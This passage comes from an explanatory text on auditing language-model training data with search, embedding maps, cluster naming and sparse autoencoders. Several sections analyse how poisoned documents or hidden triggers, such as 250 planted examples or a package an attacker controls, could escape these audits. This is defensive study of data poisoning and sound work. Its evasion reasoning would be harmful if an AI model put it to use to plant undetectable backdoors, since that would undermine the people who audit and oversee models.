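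An index shows where a phrase is in the files but not when the model processed it, because developers usually shuffle the data before training. *TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that displays data in training order for models trained with Megatron-LM or related software. The user enters a training step number and sees the batch of text that the model processed at that step, which is useful when the model's prediction error suddenly jumps. Khan and colleagues cite the OLMo developers, who looked up the batches behind such jumps and found text that repeated the same phrases. An auditor with two saved copies of a model, one good and one faulty, could also read what the model processed between the two saves. TokenSmith includes phrase search and lets users edit single sequences without preparing the whole corpus again, which can take more than a day.

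### The searcher has to guess the words

A small difference in wording can make a search miss most of what an auditor wants. In FineWeb-Edu, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times. "Olympic gold medalist", without the s, occurs 95,816 times. An auditor who searched for the first version would get hundreds of good results and have no reason to suspect that they had missed more than 99 percent of the mentions.

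The WIMBD team's figures on toxic language show the same problem on a larger scale. The team searched C4 for a list of offensive terms and found them in 0.01 percent of documents. A classifier, a program trained on examples of toxic and harmless text, flagged 5.75 percent. The makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a blocklist, a method that a later section examines, so few pages with offensive terms remained. Some of the 5.75 percent are probably false alarms, since the classifier flags a whole document if it rates one sentence as toxic. But a word list cannot measure the toxicity of a corpus already filtered with a similar list. Word lists can also overstate toxicity. This one gave its highest rate, 17 percent, for peS2o, a collection of academic papers.

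*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, provides the classic evidence on this problem. It studied lawyers who were defending a company in a lawsuit and had about 40,000 documents to search. The lawyers said they needed at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request. Trained staff ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they were satisfied they had enough. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge those too. On average, the searches had found only about 20 percent of the relevant documents.

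The lawyers had little reason to doubt the searches, because they could see the precision (79 percent of the documents they received were relevant) but not the recall. The relevant documents that the searches missed used words nobody had thought to search for. For example, the case concerned an accident, but many people who wrote about it called it an "event", an "incident" or a "problem".

An auditor of training data has a harder task in some ways than the lawyers, who knew their case well and had a small collection written mostly by engineers and managers. A web corpus contains slang, misspellings and hundreds of languages, and an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would guess. How much it matters if a search misses documents depends on its purpose. A few examples are enough to show that a corpus contains stolen passwords, but removing them all requires high recall.

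### Finding words the searcher did not think of

The oldest remedy is query expansion, which adds related words to the query, taken from a thesaurus or from the search results. Suppose an auditor searches for "anorexia" and collects 200 forum posts that encourage it. If a word occurs in 40 of them but in only one of every 100,000 documents in the corpus, it is 20,000 times as common in the posts as in the corpus overall and is probably the group's slang. She adds it to the query, reads the new results and repeats the process. Expansion usually lowers precision. For example, members of such forums call the illness "ana", and a search for that word also returns every page about a woman named Ana.

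Infini-gram can show which words follow a phrase in the corpus and how often each one does. An auditor could type the beginning of a typical sentence and see how it continues in the corpus.

Software can also allow for variation automatically. Elasticsearch's fuzzy search accepts words that differ from the query by a letter or two, which catches typing errors but can also match "climate" with "climax". SoftMatcha 2 compares meaning instead of spelling. It accepts words whose embeddings are similar to those of the query words, as well as small insertions and deletions. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and does the same for "medal". Discarding combinations early, together with two related shortcuts, reduces the growth in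 lookups from 5.2-fold to about 2.3-fold with each word of the query. Over ten words, the number of lookups grows about 4,000-fold instead of 14-million-fold.

Yoneda and colleagues tested the method on 2,564 benchmark questions. Exact search found 338 of them in FineWeb-Edu, and the softer search found 36 more. The team read those 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. One was a mathematics problem that appeared in the corpus with different numbers, followed by its solution. The gain is modest, at least for benchmark questions, which people tend to copy word for word. The method compares words one to one, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

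Embedding search returns whole passages whose embeddings are close to that of the query. It could find a post about hiding meals from one's parents even if the post never mentions an illness. It needs a lot of computing because a neural network must first process the entire corpus. Storing the embeddings is less of a problem. One embedding per document, with 768 numbers of 2 bytes each, would take about 560 gigabytes for C4 and 5.9 terabytes for Dolma 3 Mix.

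The results are also less definite, because every passage has some similarity to the query. The auditor has to choose a cut-off, and there is no exact count as there is for a phrase. An embedding mostly captures the general topic, so pages that spread a false claim tend to be close to pages that refute it, and a strange phrase in an otherwise normal document barely changes the document's embedding. An auditor looking for a known trigger would do better with a suffix array.

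Auditors can also take search terms from the trained model's answers. If a model keeps recommending the same obscure supplement, they can search the training data for the supplement's name and the sentences around it. OLMoTrace (described later) automates part of this by matching a model's answers word for word against its training text. Keyword search also helped teams in an auditing game (described later), where they had to find a problem that researchers had planted. Taking search terms from the model works only after training and only for behaviour that somebody has noticed, so auditors can't search for a backdoor this way until somebody comes across its trigger.

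## Drawing a map of the documents

With a map of the documents, an auditor can find things they wouldn't have thought to search for. Software computes an embedding for each document, reduces it to two numbers and uses them as the coordinates of a dot. Texts with similar meaning usually end up near each other. The auditor looks for odd groups of dots, zooms in and reads the documents.

Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions is called projection. An embedding typically has several hundred numbers, so projection discards most of their information. It can also produce groups and gaps that the original embeddings do not have.

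### From text to dots

The auditor first decides what each dot on the map represents. If a dot represents a whole forum thread, one dangerous paragraph will barely change its position. Splitting documents into passages gives that paragraph its own dot but produces many more dots. Dolma 3 Mix averages about 1,500 tokens per document, so splitting its 3.87 billion documents into 250-token passages would produce roughly 24 billion dots.

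An auditor mapping fine-tuning examples can embed the prompt, the response or both. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 examples that answer many kinds of questions with the same praise for one company. These examples would be scattered among ordinary questions on a map of the prompts but would cluster together on a map of the responses.

An embedding model then turns each text into numbers, and its mistakes carry over to the map. Duderstadt, Nussbaum and van der Maaten (2025), in *NOMAD Projection*, mapped Wikipedia in many languages and found articles on frog species next to articles on Homer. The projection had not caused this. In the original embeddings, Homer was closer to one of the frogs than to the Iliad, perhaps because the scientific names of frogs look Greek. (An ancient parody of the Iliad, about a war between frogs and mice, appeared between the two groups, where it belongs.)

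Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest common projection method. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and plots each document's position along the two. The plot preserves large distances fairly well if these two directions account for most of the variation, but in text they may account for very little. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, and the map was blurred because the first two directions captured only 6.6 percent of the variation. Two dots that overlap on it can be far apart in the remaining 766 dimensions.

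Most text maps use t-SNE or UMAP, which largely give up on long distances and concentrate on keeping each document close to its nearest neighbours. For each document, t-SNE gives every other document a weight that falls with their distance d in the original space:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all other documents

The program sets the width σ separately for each document so that all of them have about the same effective number of neighbours. This number, called the perplexity, is often around 30. The program then moves the dots until weights calculated from the map match the original weights as closely as possible.

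UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), begins by linking each document to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them. Every pair of documents gets a link strength v between 0 and 1, which is 0 for most pairs. The pair also gets a closeness w on the map, which is near 1 when the dots touch and near 0 when they are far apart. UMAP moves the dots to reduce a penalty, which *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) writes as the sum over all pairs of:

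v × ln(v / w) + (1 − v) × ln((1 − v) / (1 − w))

For two strongly linked documents (v = 1), only the first half applies. The penalty is 0.69 when w is 0.5 and 4.6 when w is 0.01, so UMAP pulls them together. For two unlinked documents (v = 0), only the second half applies, and the penalty falls from 0.69 at w = 0.5 to 0.01 at w = 0.01 and 0.001 at w = 0.001. UMAP therefore pushes them apart, but once they are far apart, more distance barely changes the penalty. A group of recipes could therefore be near the group of football reports or on the far side of the map at almost the same total penalty.

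On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP and t-SNE both produced groups that matched recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE made smaller ones easier to see, such as individual countries within a group about countries. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact.

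Finally, the auditor chooses how to draw the result. When millions of dots overlap, the ones drawn last cover the others, and a small group can disappear under a large one. De Bodt and colleagues recommend small, transparent dots drawn in random order. The auditor can instead shade the map by density, which shows where most of the corpus lies. A handful of unusual documents barely changes the shading, so density views are better for getting an overview than for finding such documents.

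### Tools for exploring a map

A map is of little use unless the auditor can also read the documents it plots. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool from Apple that runs mostly in a web browser. The user loads a data file and picks the column to embed. The tool computes the embeddings, projects them with UMAP, and finds and names clusters automatically (the next section covers such names). Beside the map, it draws a chart for every other column, such as date or source.

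All these views are linked. In one of the paper's examples, a user explores 196,630 wine reviews and selects the United States, France and Italy in the country chart. The map highlights the 140,732 matching reviews, and the other charts update to show only those. The user can click on any dot to read its review, or search for the reviews with the most similar embeddings. An auditor of the Slovak web corpus could select the 2023 crawl in a date chart to highlight the content farm's part of the map.

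Ren and colleagues measured the tool's drawing speed on an Apple M1 Pro, a laptop chip. It redrew up to 4 million dots 60 times a second, which looks smooth, and more than 10 million dots 25 times a second. Density shading of 5 million dots slowed from 46 to 33 redraws a second on a larger display. The tests used artificial data and timed only the drawing, not the much longer work of computing embeddings and running UMAP.

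The rest of the evaluation is thin. Two of the tool's developers compared its features with those of five other tools, and the team did no user study. The tool can't show two datasets side by side, so an auditor comparing a corpus before and after filtering has to load both versions as one file and colour the dots by version.

Texture, a free tool from Carnegie Mellon University, uses most of the screen to show the documents' text. Epperson, Mathur and colleagues (2025) designed it around attributes, which are any facts about a document that the user has already computed. An attribute can have one value per document, such as a date, or several, such as a list of authors. It can also belong to particular words or phrases in the text. If the user selects "refuse" in a chart of common words, Texture lists the documents that contain it, highlights the word in each, and updates the map and the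 other charts. Texture keeps such filters fast by storing each multi-valued attribute in a separate table linked to the documents.

Epperson and colleagues tested Texture with ten people, mostly researchers, who brought datasets of 100 to 16,000 documents that they had already analysed. In the first session, participants showed how they normally worked. Eight read a few examples, often just the first rows of the file. Only one had ever computed embeddings for their data. In the second session, they explored the same data with Texture. All ten used the map, and seven used the search for similar documents. On average, participants rated their agreement that they had learned new things about their data at 4.6 on a five-point scale.

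Two participants found serious faults in their data. One was studying 15,000 Reddit posts and noticed many small clusters around the edge of the map, all made up of the same post. That post accounted for almost a third of the data. The other was building a fine-tuning dataset and found that about 30 percent of its prompts began with identical text and differed only at the end. This participant said that "AI people hate looking at data" and that the tool made it kind of fun.

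These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group. The participants were seeing their data for at least the second time, and the research team had prepared the data and its embeddings. A program that counts identical texts would have found the Reddit duplicates immediately, without a map, and the participant had noticed the post recurring while reading. The near-identical prompts are better evidence for the map, because simple duplicate counts miss them.

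WizMap, from 2023, also draws millions of dots in a browser. It labels regions with summaries that grow more detailed as the user zooms in, like place names on an online street map. Nomic Atlas, a commercial cloud service, adds search by word and by meaning, but using it means sending the data to another company. Nomic also developed the projection method that Duderstadt and colleagues used for the Wikipedia map. The method divides the work among several graphics processors, and eight of them projected 60 million articles in about 5.8 hours.

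Embeddings are less good at showing that many texts have the same form. "Music that sounds like nature" and "films that feel like dreams" have different subjects, so their dots may be far apart, but a model trained on thousands of such phrases could learn to overuse the pattern. *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023) introduces LinguisticLens, a tool for finding such near-duplicates in text written by language models. To compare two examples by wording or grammar, it breaks each into short sequences of words or parts of speech, counts the sequences they share and divides by the length of the longer example. It then shows each cluster as a column headed by its most common pattern, such as "music you can [verb] to".

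The team tried LinguisticLens on two sets of 500 examples, which a language model had expanded from five to ten handwritten ones. The dialogue set contained many repetitions of "what is your favorite". But in a set of music requests, the user welcomed a cluster of similar phrases, such as "best music from the 90s" and "best music from the 70s", and wanted more decades. A person therefore has to decide whether the repetition the software finds is a fault. The tool works best on texts of fewer than ten tokens, so it suits short prompts better than web pages or long responses.

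### Gaps, sizes and distances

A wide gap on a t-SNE or UMAP map of documents may not indicate a large difference between the documents on either side. People assume it does because they read the map as they would read a map of a country.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) explain one reason in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. If every squared distance in the original data grows by the same amount C, each term in the t-SNE weights is multiplied by exp(−C / 2σ²). That factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the map stays the same. Suppose documents in the same group are 1 unit apart and documents in different groups are 2 units apart. Adding 99 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, gives 100 and 103, which are distances of 10 and 10.15. t-SNE can draw exactly the same map before and after this change, even though the groups go from clearly separate to barely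 distinguishable.

The team demonstrated this with real measurements of 2,638 cells. They built an "impostor" dataset that had almost no separation between clusters but produced essentially the same map as the original data. UMAP moved some of the impostor's clusters but drew them just as distinctly. Embeddings with hundreds of dimensions are at particular risk, because distances between their points tend to be nearly equal.

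Cluster size is no more reliable. Because t-SNE gives every document about the same effective number of neighbours, it stretches tightly packed groups and squeezes loose ones. Ten thousand near-copies of one advertisement can therefore cover as much of the map as ten thousand varied essays. The number of clusters can also mislead. The repeated Reddit post in the Texture study appeared as many separate clusters, although the copies were identical. The software had probably linked each copy to an arbitrary few of the others, which left many small groups with no links between them.

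Maps can also make a continuous range look more divided than it is. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Web pages that mix health advice with advertising could likewise end up in either the health cluster or the advertising cluster, and the auditor would see two separate categories where the corpus has a gradual transition.

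Unusual documents may not stand out on the map. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay outside the normal range in the original data. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. They also proved that a t-SNE map cannot place an extreme outlier much further from the rest of the data than about 3.3 times the width of that data, however remote the outlier really is. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width.

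In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of outliers, listing outlier detection among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP. They base this partly on an earlier experiment in which people spotted outliers better with these methods than with PCA. The conflicting results come from different data, and each may hold for the data it came from. The document behind an isolated dot is worth reading, but a map without such dots is poor evidence that a corpus has no strange documents.

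Jeon and colleagues agree with the other critics that t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable for judging how far apart two clusters are. They also consider them unsuitable for judging how dense clusters are or how well two labelled classes separate, but suitable for finding neighbours and clusters. Of the 136 visual analytics papers they reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and researchers often used both methods for the unsuitable tasks too. In 44 percent of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of projection method. The pattern was much the same in papers published after well-known guides to the two methods appeared in 2016 and 2019.

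The team also interviewed 12 people who regularly use projections. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of the four could hardly tell these apart. The review looked at whether each method suited its task and did not establish that any paper's conclusions were wrong. The problem may also be worst in this field, since *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

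On a very large map, most of a document's nearest neighbours change, even though these methods are meant to preserve them. Duderstadt and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbours of each document in PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and checked how many were still among its ten nearest on the map. Their own method kept 6.1 percent and a standard t-SNE program kept 6.2 percent. Many of the others are presumably still in the same general area, so a region's topic can be right even though the dots beside a suspicious document are usually not the documents most like it. An auditor can find the most similar documents with the tool's similarity search, provided that it works on the original embeddings.

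### Checking a suspicious group

An auditor who sees a small, isolated group of documents on a map can first rerun the projection with a different random seed, which changes the starting positions or the order of the adjustments. She can also change the perplexity or the number of neighbours. If the same documents separate each time, the group is less likely to be an accident of one run. The gap around it may still be an artefact, because t-SNE exaggerates weak separation in the same way on every run.

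A better test uses the original embeddings. Suppose the island has 40 documents, and the auditor looks up the ten nearest neighbours of each one in the original space. If 380 of these 400 neighbours are also on the island, its members resemble each other more than they resemble anything else. If only 60 are, the projection has probably separated the island from a larger region.

She can judge the gap with the silhouette score. A document's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. In the example above, where t-SNE draws the same map for two datasets, a document scores 0.5 when a is 1 and b is 2, but only 0.015 when a is 10 and b is 10.15.

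None of these checks would have caught the grouping of Homer with the frogs, because the embeddings themselves put them together. An auditor can guard against such errors by embedding the group again with a different model or by reading it. De Bodt and colleagues treat every pattern on a map as a hypothesis to test by other means, and they advise against running further analysis, such as clustering, on the two-dimensional positions. Embedding Atlas does this when it groups dots by their density on the map, so its automatic clusters need the same checks as clusters a person picks out by eye.

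### Which bad data a map can show

Maps are best at revealing large amounts of similar text. The Slovak content farm made up 5.32 percent of its corpus, so a map of a million documents would include about 53,000 of the farm's pages. Templates, leftover menus and repetitive synthetic prompts also tend to form visible groups, so an auditor can find them without knowing beforehand that they exist.

Harmful text shows up on the map if it has a topic of its own. Forum posts that encourage eating disorders would probably form a region, though perhaps together with articles by doctors who treat the disorders. An otherwise ordinary film review with one cruel remark would appear among the other film reviews. Wrong labels cannot affect the map if the software embeds only the text, but they may become visible when the auditor colours the dots by label and sees one red dot in a blue area. A later section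 develops this idea.

Whether an auditor can find poisoned documents on a map depends on how many of them are on it and how much they resemble each other. Suppose again that C4 contains 250 poisoned documents, and that an auditor maps a random sample of 10 million documents, about as many as Embedding Atlas can handle. The sample is 2.7 percent of the corpus, so it will contain about 7 of the poisoned documents, and usually between 3 and 12. If the 250 were in Dolma 3 Mix instead, a sample of the same size would probably contain none of them.

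If the poisoned documents are nearly identical, the seven may form a speck. The auditor will have to zoom in to see it, since a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels has only one pixel for every four documents. If each zoomed-in view shows about 10,000 documents, she has 1,000 views to look through, which takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. Harmless specks, such as cookie notices and product listings, will take up more of her time, because there may be thousands of them and she has to open each one to tell whether it matters. Even so, the whole search could take a few weeks, compared with 18 years for random reading. Once she has read the seven and noticed a phrase they share, she can find the other 243 by searching the full corpus for it.

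The speck may still not appear. At a perplexity of 30, a group of seven documents is too small to supply enough neighbours for its own members, so t-SNE also links them to other documents, which can draw them into a larger cluster. An attacker also has good reason to avoid near-copies, because developers routinely remove duplicates before training.

If the attacker instead hides one trigger phrase in 250 articles on different subjects, the seven sampled articles will be in seven different places on the map, each surrounded by normal articles on its subject. Mapping all 365 million documents would not help, because the 250 articles would still be scattered and would not form a visible cluster.

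Maps suit fine-tuning data much better than pretraining corpora. All 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT would fit on one map that still redraws smoothly, so an auditor would not need to sample them. If 250 poisoned examples had similar responses, they could form a group large enough to notice. An auditor can get the same benefit in a pretraining corpus by mapping one source at a time, although poisoned documents would still stand out only if their text was similar.

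## Describing clusters and datasets in words

A map of a fine-tuning dataset may show hundreds of clusters, and an auditor needs to know what each one contains before deciding which to read. Software can list a cluster's distinctive words, or a language model can summarise some of its documents. A newer method gives each document a list of named features, such as "polite refusal" or "LaTeX formula", which the auditor can count and compare without needing clusters.

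### Naming a cluster

The simplest kind of name is a list of words that are more common in the cluster than elsewhere. Suppose a cluster holds 5 percent of a dataset's documents, and the word "theorem" occurs in 400 documents overall. If the word were spread evenly, 20 of those documents would be in the cluster. If the cluster contains 300 of them instead, a score based on the chi-square statistic, (observed − expected)² / expected, is 3,920. The word "example" scores only 4.5 if it occurs in 230 of the cluster's documents and the expected number is 200.

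Topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation also use word counts, but they find the groups themselves. They treat a topic as a set of word probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics, then adjust both to fit the text. A page can be 70 percent cooking and 30 percent travel. The auditor still gets only a list of words for each topic and has to work out what the words have in common.

Bunka, a free tool that de Dampierre, Mogoutov and Baumard (2024) present in *Towards Transparency*, combines word lists with a map. The team used it to embed 9,333 prompts that volunteers wrote for fine-tuning, project them with UMAP, divide them into 15 clusters and name each cluster by its ten most distinctive nouns. Users can replace these names by hand or have a language model do it. The clusters depend considerably on the embedding model. Clusters from two of the best-ranked models had an agreement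 score of 0.42, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

Current tools usually have a language model name each cluster. Toponymy, a free Python library, sends the model typical documents, key phrases and the names of any smaller clusters inside the cluster, then has it reword names that are too similar. According to its guide *Topic summaries and explanations*, Toponymy can also produce a summary, an explanation and a score for how specific the topic is.

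A fluent name can make a doubtful cluster look convincing. *A Categorical Description of Hierarchical Topic Modelling* (2026) used Toponymy on clusters found in a two-dimensional UMAP projection, the practice de Bodt and colleagues advise against. If the projection has split one group in two, the rewording step will make the two halves sound more different than they are.

### How a good name can hide bad documents

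Suppose a cluster contains 5,000 answers to questions about reading files in Python, and 100 of them load a software package that an attacker controls. The naming tool shows a language model 32 answers chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 100 is about 0.98^32, or 52 percent. Even if it contains some, the model will probably still call the cluster "Reading files in Python", because that is what the answers have in common. The name is correct, but it gives the auditor no reason to open the cluster.

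Describing a cluster by its most typical documents makes it look more uniform than it is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave an LLM judge four sentences from one cluster and an intruder from another, and tested whether the judge could find the intruder. It succeeded about 94 percent of the time when the four sentences came from the cluster's centre, but 72 to 77 percent when they were random members.

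*TopicMerge* (2026) instead picks documents that are as far apart as possible, for example 32 per cluster. This makes unusual documents more likely to reach the language model, but the model is still prompted for common themes. Rare themes can also be lost when the model reads everything. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) summarised social media posts in batches of 32, then merged the summaries into one or two sentences per cluster. A theme found in 2 percent of posts could disappear at either step. Human reviewers judged the resulting names largely faithful, but they saw at most ten posts per cluster, chosen the same way as the model's.

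A tool can have good overall accuracy and still miss a minority of documents. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for summarising chatbot use, reports that the tool recovered the known topics of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94 percent accuracy. This is strong evidence that it gets the main subjects right, but little evidence that it detects a few odd conversations within a subject. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to read about 150 documents from a cluster to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 2 percent of them.

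### How a sparse autoencoder works

The numbers in an ordinary embedding have no clear meaning, so an auditor can tell that two documents are similar but not how. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in which many entries correspond to something a person can name.

When a language model reads a text, it produces a list of internal numbers, x, for each token. The SAE's encoder turns x into a list of features, a, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

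a = ReLU(W × x + b)

x̂ = V × a + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in a)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt numbers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features. Suppose λ is 0.05. Using three features with a total strength of 3 and an error of 0.10 gives a total of 0.25. Using fifty features with a total strength of 8 reduces the error to 0.02 but gives a total of 0.42, so training favours the three. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that both designs are based on the idea that a large collection covers many concepts while any one passage contains only a few.

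Training an SAE produces features without names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of SAEs for examining datasets. The paper names each feature by showing a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. The model then writes a short label for what sets the first ten apart, such as "mentions of dogs".

This method describes a whole document by taking each feature's highest value on any token. If "mentions of dogs" reaches 4.1 on one token and is zero everywhere else, the document gets 4.1 for that feature. One dangerous paragraph in a long forum thread can therefore show up clearly, unlike in an ordinary embedding.

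The SAE does not have to come from the model whose data is being audited. Jiang and colleagues ran all their texts through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and used an existing SAE from the company Goodfire. Of its 65,536 features, 61,521 had names. The researchers suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire removed many harmful features, which would be a serious omission for an auditor looking for harmful text.

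### Comparing two datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested SAEs on four tasks, starting with finding how two datasets differ. For each feature, they calculated the share of documents in each dataset that activate it, then listed the features with the largest differences. A language model condensed the list into at most ten hypotheses, and an LLM judge checked each hypothesis against the texts.

The method did about as well as a language model on datasets with known differences. The tests used film descriptions sorted by genre and chatbot answers rewritten in 13 tones, and the scores measured how closely the proposed differences matched the real ones. The top SAE features averaged 0.75 out of 1 for films and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 and 0.78.

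SAEs had a clearer advantage in comparing one chatbot's answers with those of nine others. On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models. For example, SAEs found that Grok-4 offered further help or conversation 46 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. One of the language-model methods also found this difference, so the SAEs' advantage was in their hypotheses as a group.

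The SAE method also processed fewer tokens, shown in millions in the table. Both language-model methods list differences between pairs of answers, then summarise or cluster them.

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot with many others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model with its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Answers with and without a notice about testing or deployment | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

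Jiang and colleagues summarise this as using two to eight times fewer tokens. The reduction is largest with many datasets because the SAE processes each text once and the result can be reused. But the computation per token varies between models, and SAEs need more computation than ordinary embeddings. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on all of Dolma 3 Mix would take roughly twice as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The method is much more practical for fine-tuning data or a sample of a corpus.

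A difference between datasets is often easier to notice than a fault in one. An auditor who learns that 3 percent of responses contain flattery has no obvious standard for judging that figure. If the previous version of the dataset had 0.5 percent, she has a reason to investigate and can start with the added data. Comparison can also cancel errors. Suppose the "flattery" feature wrongly activates on another 2 percent of responses in both versions. The measured rates will be 5 percent and 2.5 percent, both too high, but the difference of 2.5 points is still correct.

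The same cancellation removes any real fault that both datasets share, so the choice of comparison matters. An auditor could compare a corpus before and after filtering, one contributor's examples with everyone else's, or chosen responses with rejected ones, which a later section discusses. De Dampierre and colleagues made a simple comparison of this kind with Bunka's word lists. They found 30 topics each in the answers of GPT-4 and an older LLaMA model, and 13 of the GPT-4 topics had no LLaMA counterpart.

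Small differences in feature frequency are hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 documents in each dataset and features that occur in 2 percent of them, chance alone would make a few of the 61,521 features differ by 2.5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues ignored differences below 3 points. In Dolci Instruct SFT, 3 points would be about 64,500 examples, while 250 poisoned examples would raise a feature's frequency by only 0.012 points.

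### A strange phrase in the Tulu 3 data

SAEs can also show which features tend to occur together, the second task. Jiang and colleagues measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

ln(P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))) / −ln P(both)

If two features each occur in 10 of 1,000 documents, and those are the same 10, the score is 1. If each occurs in 100 of the documents and they share 10, the number expected by chance, the score is 0. Many high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet", so the team kept only pairs whose names had dissimilar meanings.

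To test the method, the researchers hid ten texts with an odd combination of traits among 990 ordinary ones. One set was in Croatian and full of emojis, and another discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE pairs included the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, and shuffling the texts could make it miss them. In a larger test, where 1 percent of the texts were planted, it noticed the Croatian emojis in one of ten batches of 1,000 texts. The researchers knew which pairs to look for, but an auditor would have to pick them out from a list of other unexpected pairs.

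The team then examined 10,000 of the prompts and responses used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an earlier assistant model from Ai2. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The team read the matching examples and found mathematical solutions containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model method had not found this connection.

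Next, they checked whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. They compared examples with and without it, identified five features of the prompts that might trigger it, and wrote new prompts that varied those features. Tulu 3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some coding problems of that form also triggered it, although the phrase had come from mathematical examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base model, never used it.

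The phrase was harmless and came from formatting instructions given to the model that wrote the training examples. But the case is encouraging for auditors because nobody had to guess the phrase or its trigger, and the researchers confirmed the effect in the trained model. A rare backdoor would be much harder to find this way. If 250 of the 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct SFT were poisoned, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one poisoned example.

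### Grouping and searching by property

The third task was clustering by a chosen property. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems and kept only the features whose names related to step-by-step reasoning. The clusters separated solutions that used "first" and "then", those that used "so" and "since", and those that only calculated. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model had instructions to consider reasoning style.

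The new SAE clusters were less clear-cut than the ordinary ones. Given only the cluster descriptions, a language model put 55 to 75 percent of solutions back in the right SAE cluster, compared with 42 to 98 percent for the ordinary clusters.

The last task was searching for texts that have a property, which may not be the texts that discuss it. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text discussing such loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated the same French words. Across six datasets of 10,000 texts each, SAEs generally matched or beat the other search methods. They did best on chatbot text, which resembles the SAE's training data. Combining SAEs with ordinary embeddings worked better than using either alone.

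### How reliable the features are

A feature's name is a language model's guess from a few examples, and it can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. An auditor who trusted that label would draw false conclusions about the grammar of a dataset. Other names are incomplete, because a feature for a general concept can have arbitrary exceptions that activate a different feature. Counting the documents that activate the general feature will therefore miss some that contain the concept.

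Developers usually have language models both write the names and grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a visual analytics system that involves people in this process. It shows the texts that activate a feature beside explanations from three language models, and highlights where the explanations agree. The user decides whether the explanations missed a spelling pattern or a shared context, whether the feature has no coherent meaning, or whether two features divide one concept arbitrarily. A classifier then extends these judgements to similar features. Three experts tried the system on a set of 16,384 features. Agreement between the models is only indirect evidence that an explanation is right, since all three can make the same mistake.

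Retraining an SAE on the same data can also change its features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small, old language model, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75 percent of the others. Most features reappeared nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them barely changed how well the SAE rebuilt the model's internal numbers, but an attacker's trigger could be this kind of rare surface pattern.

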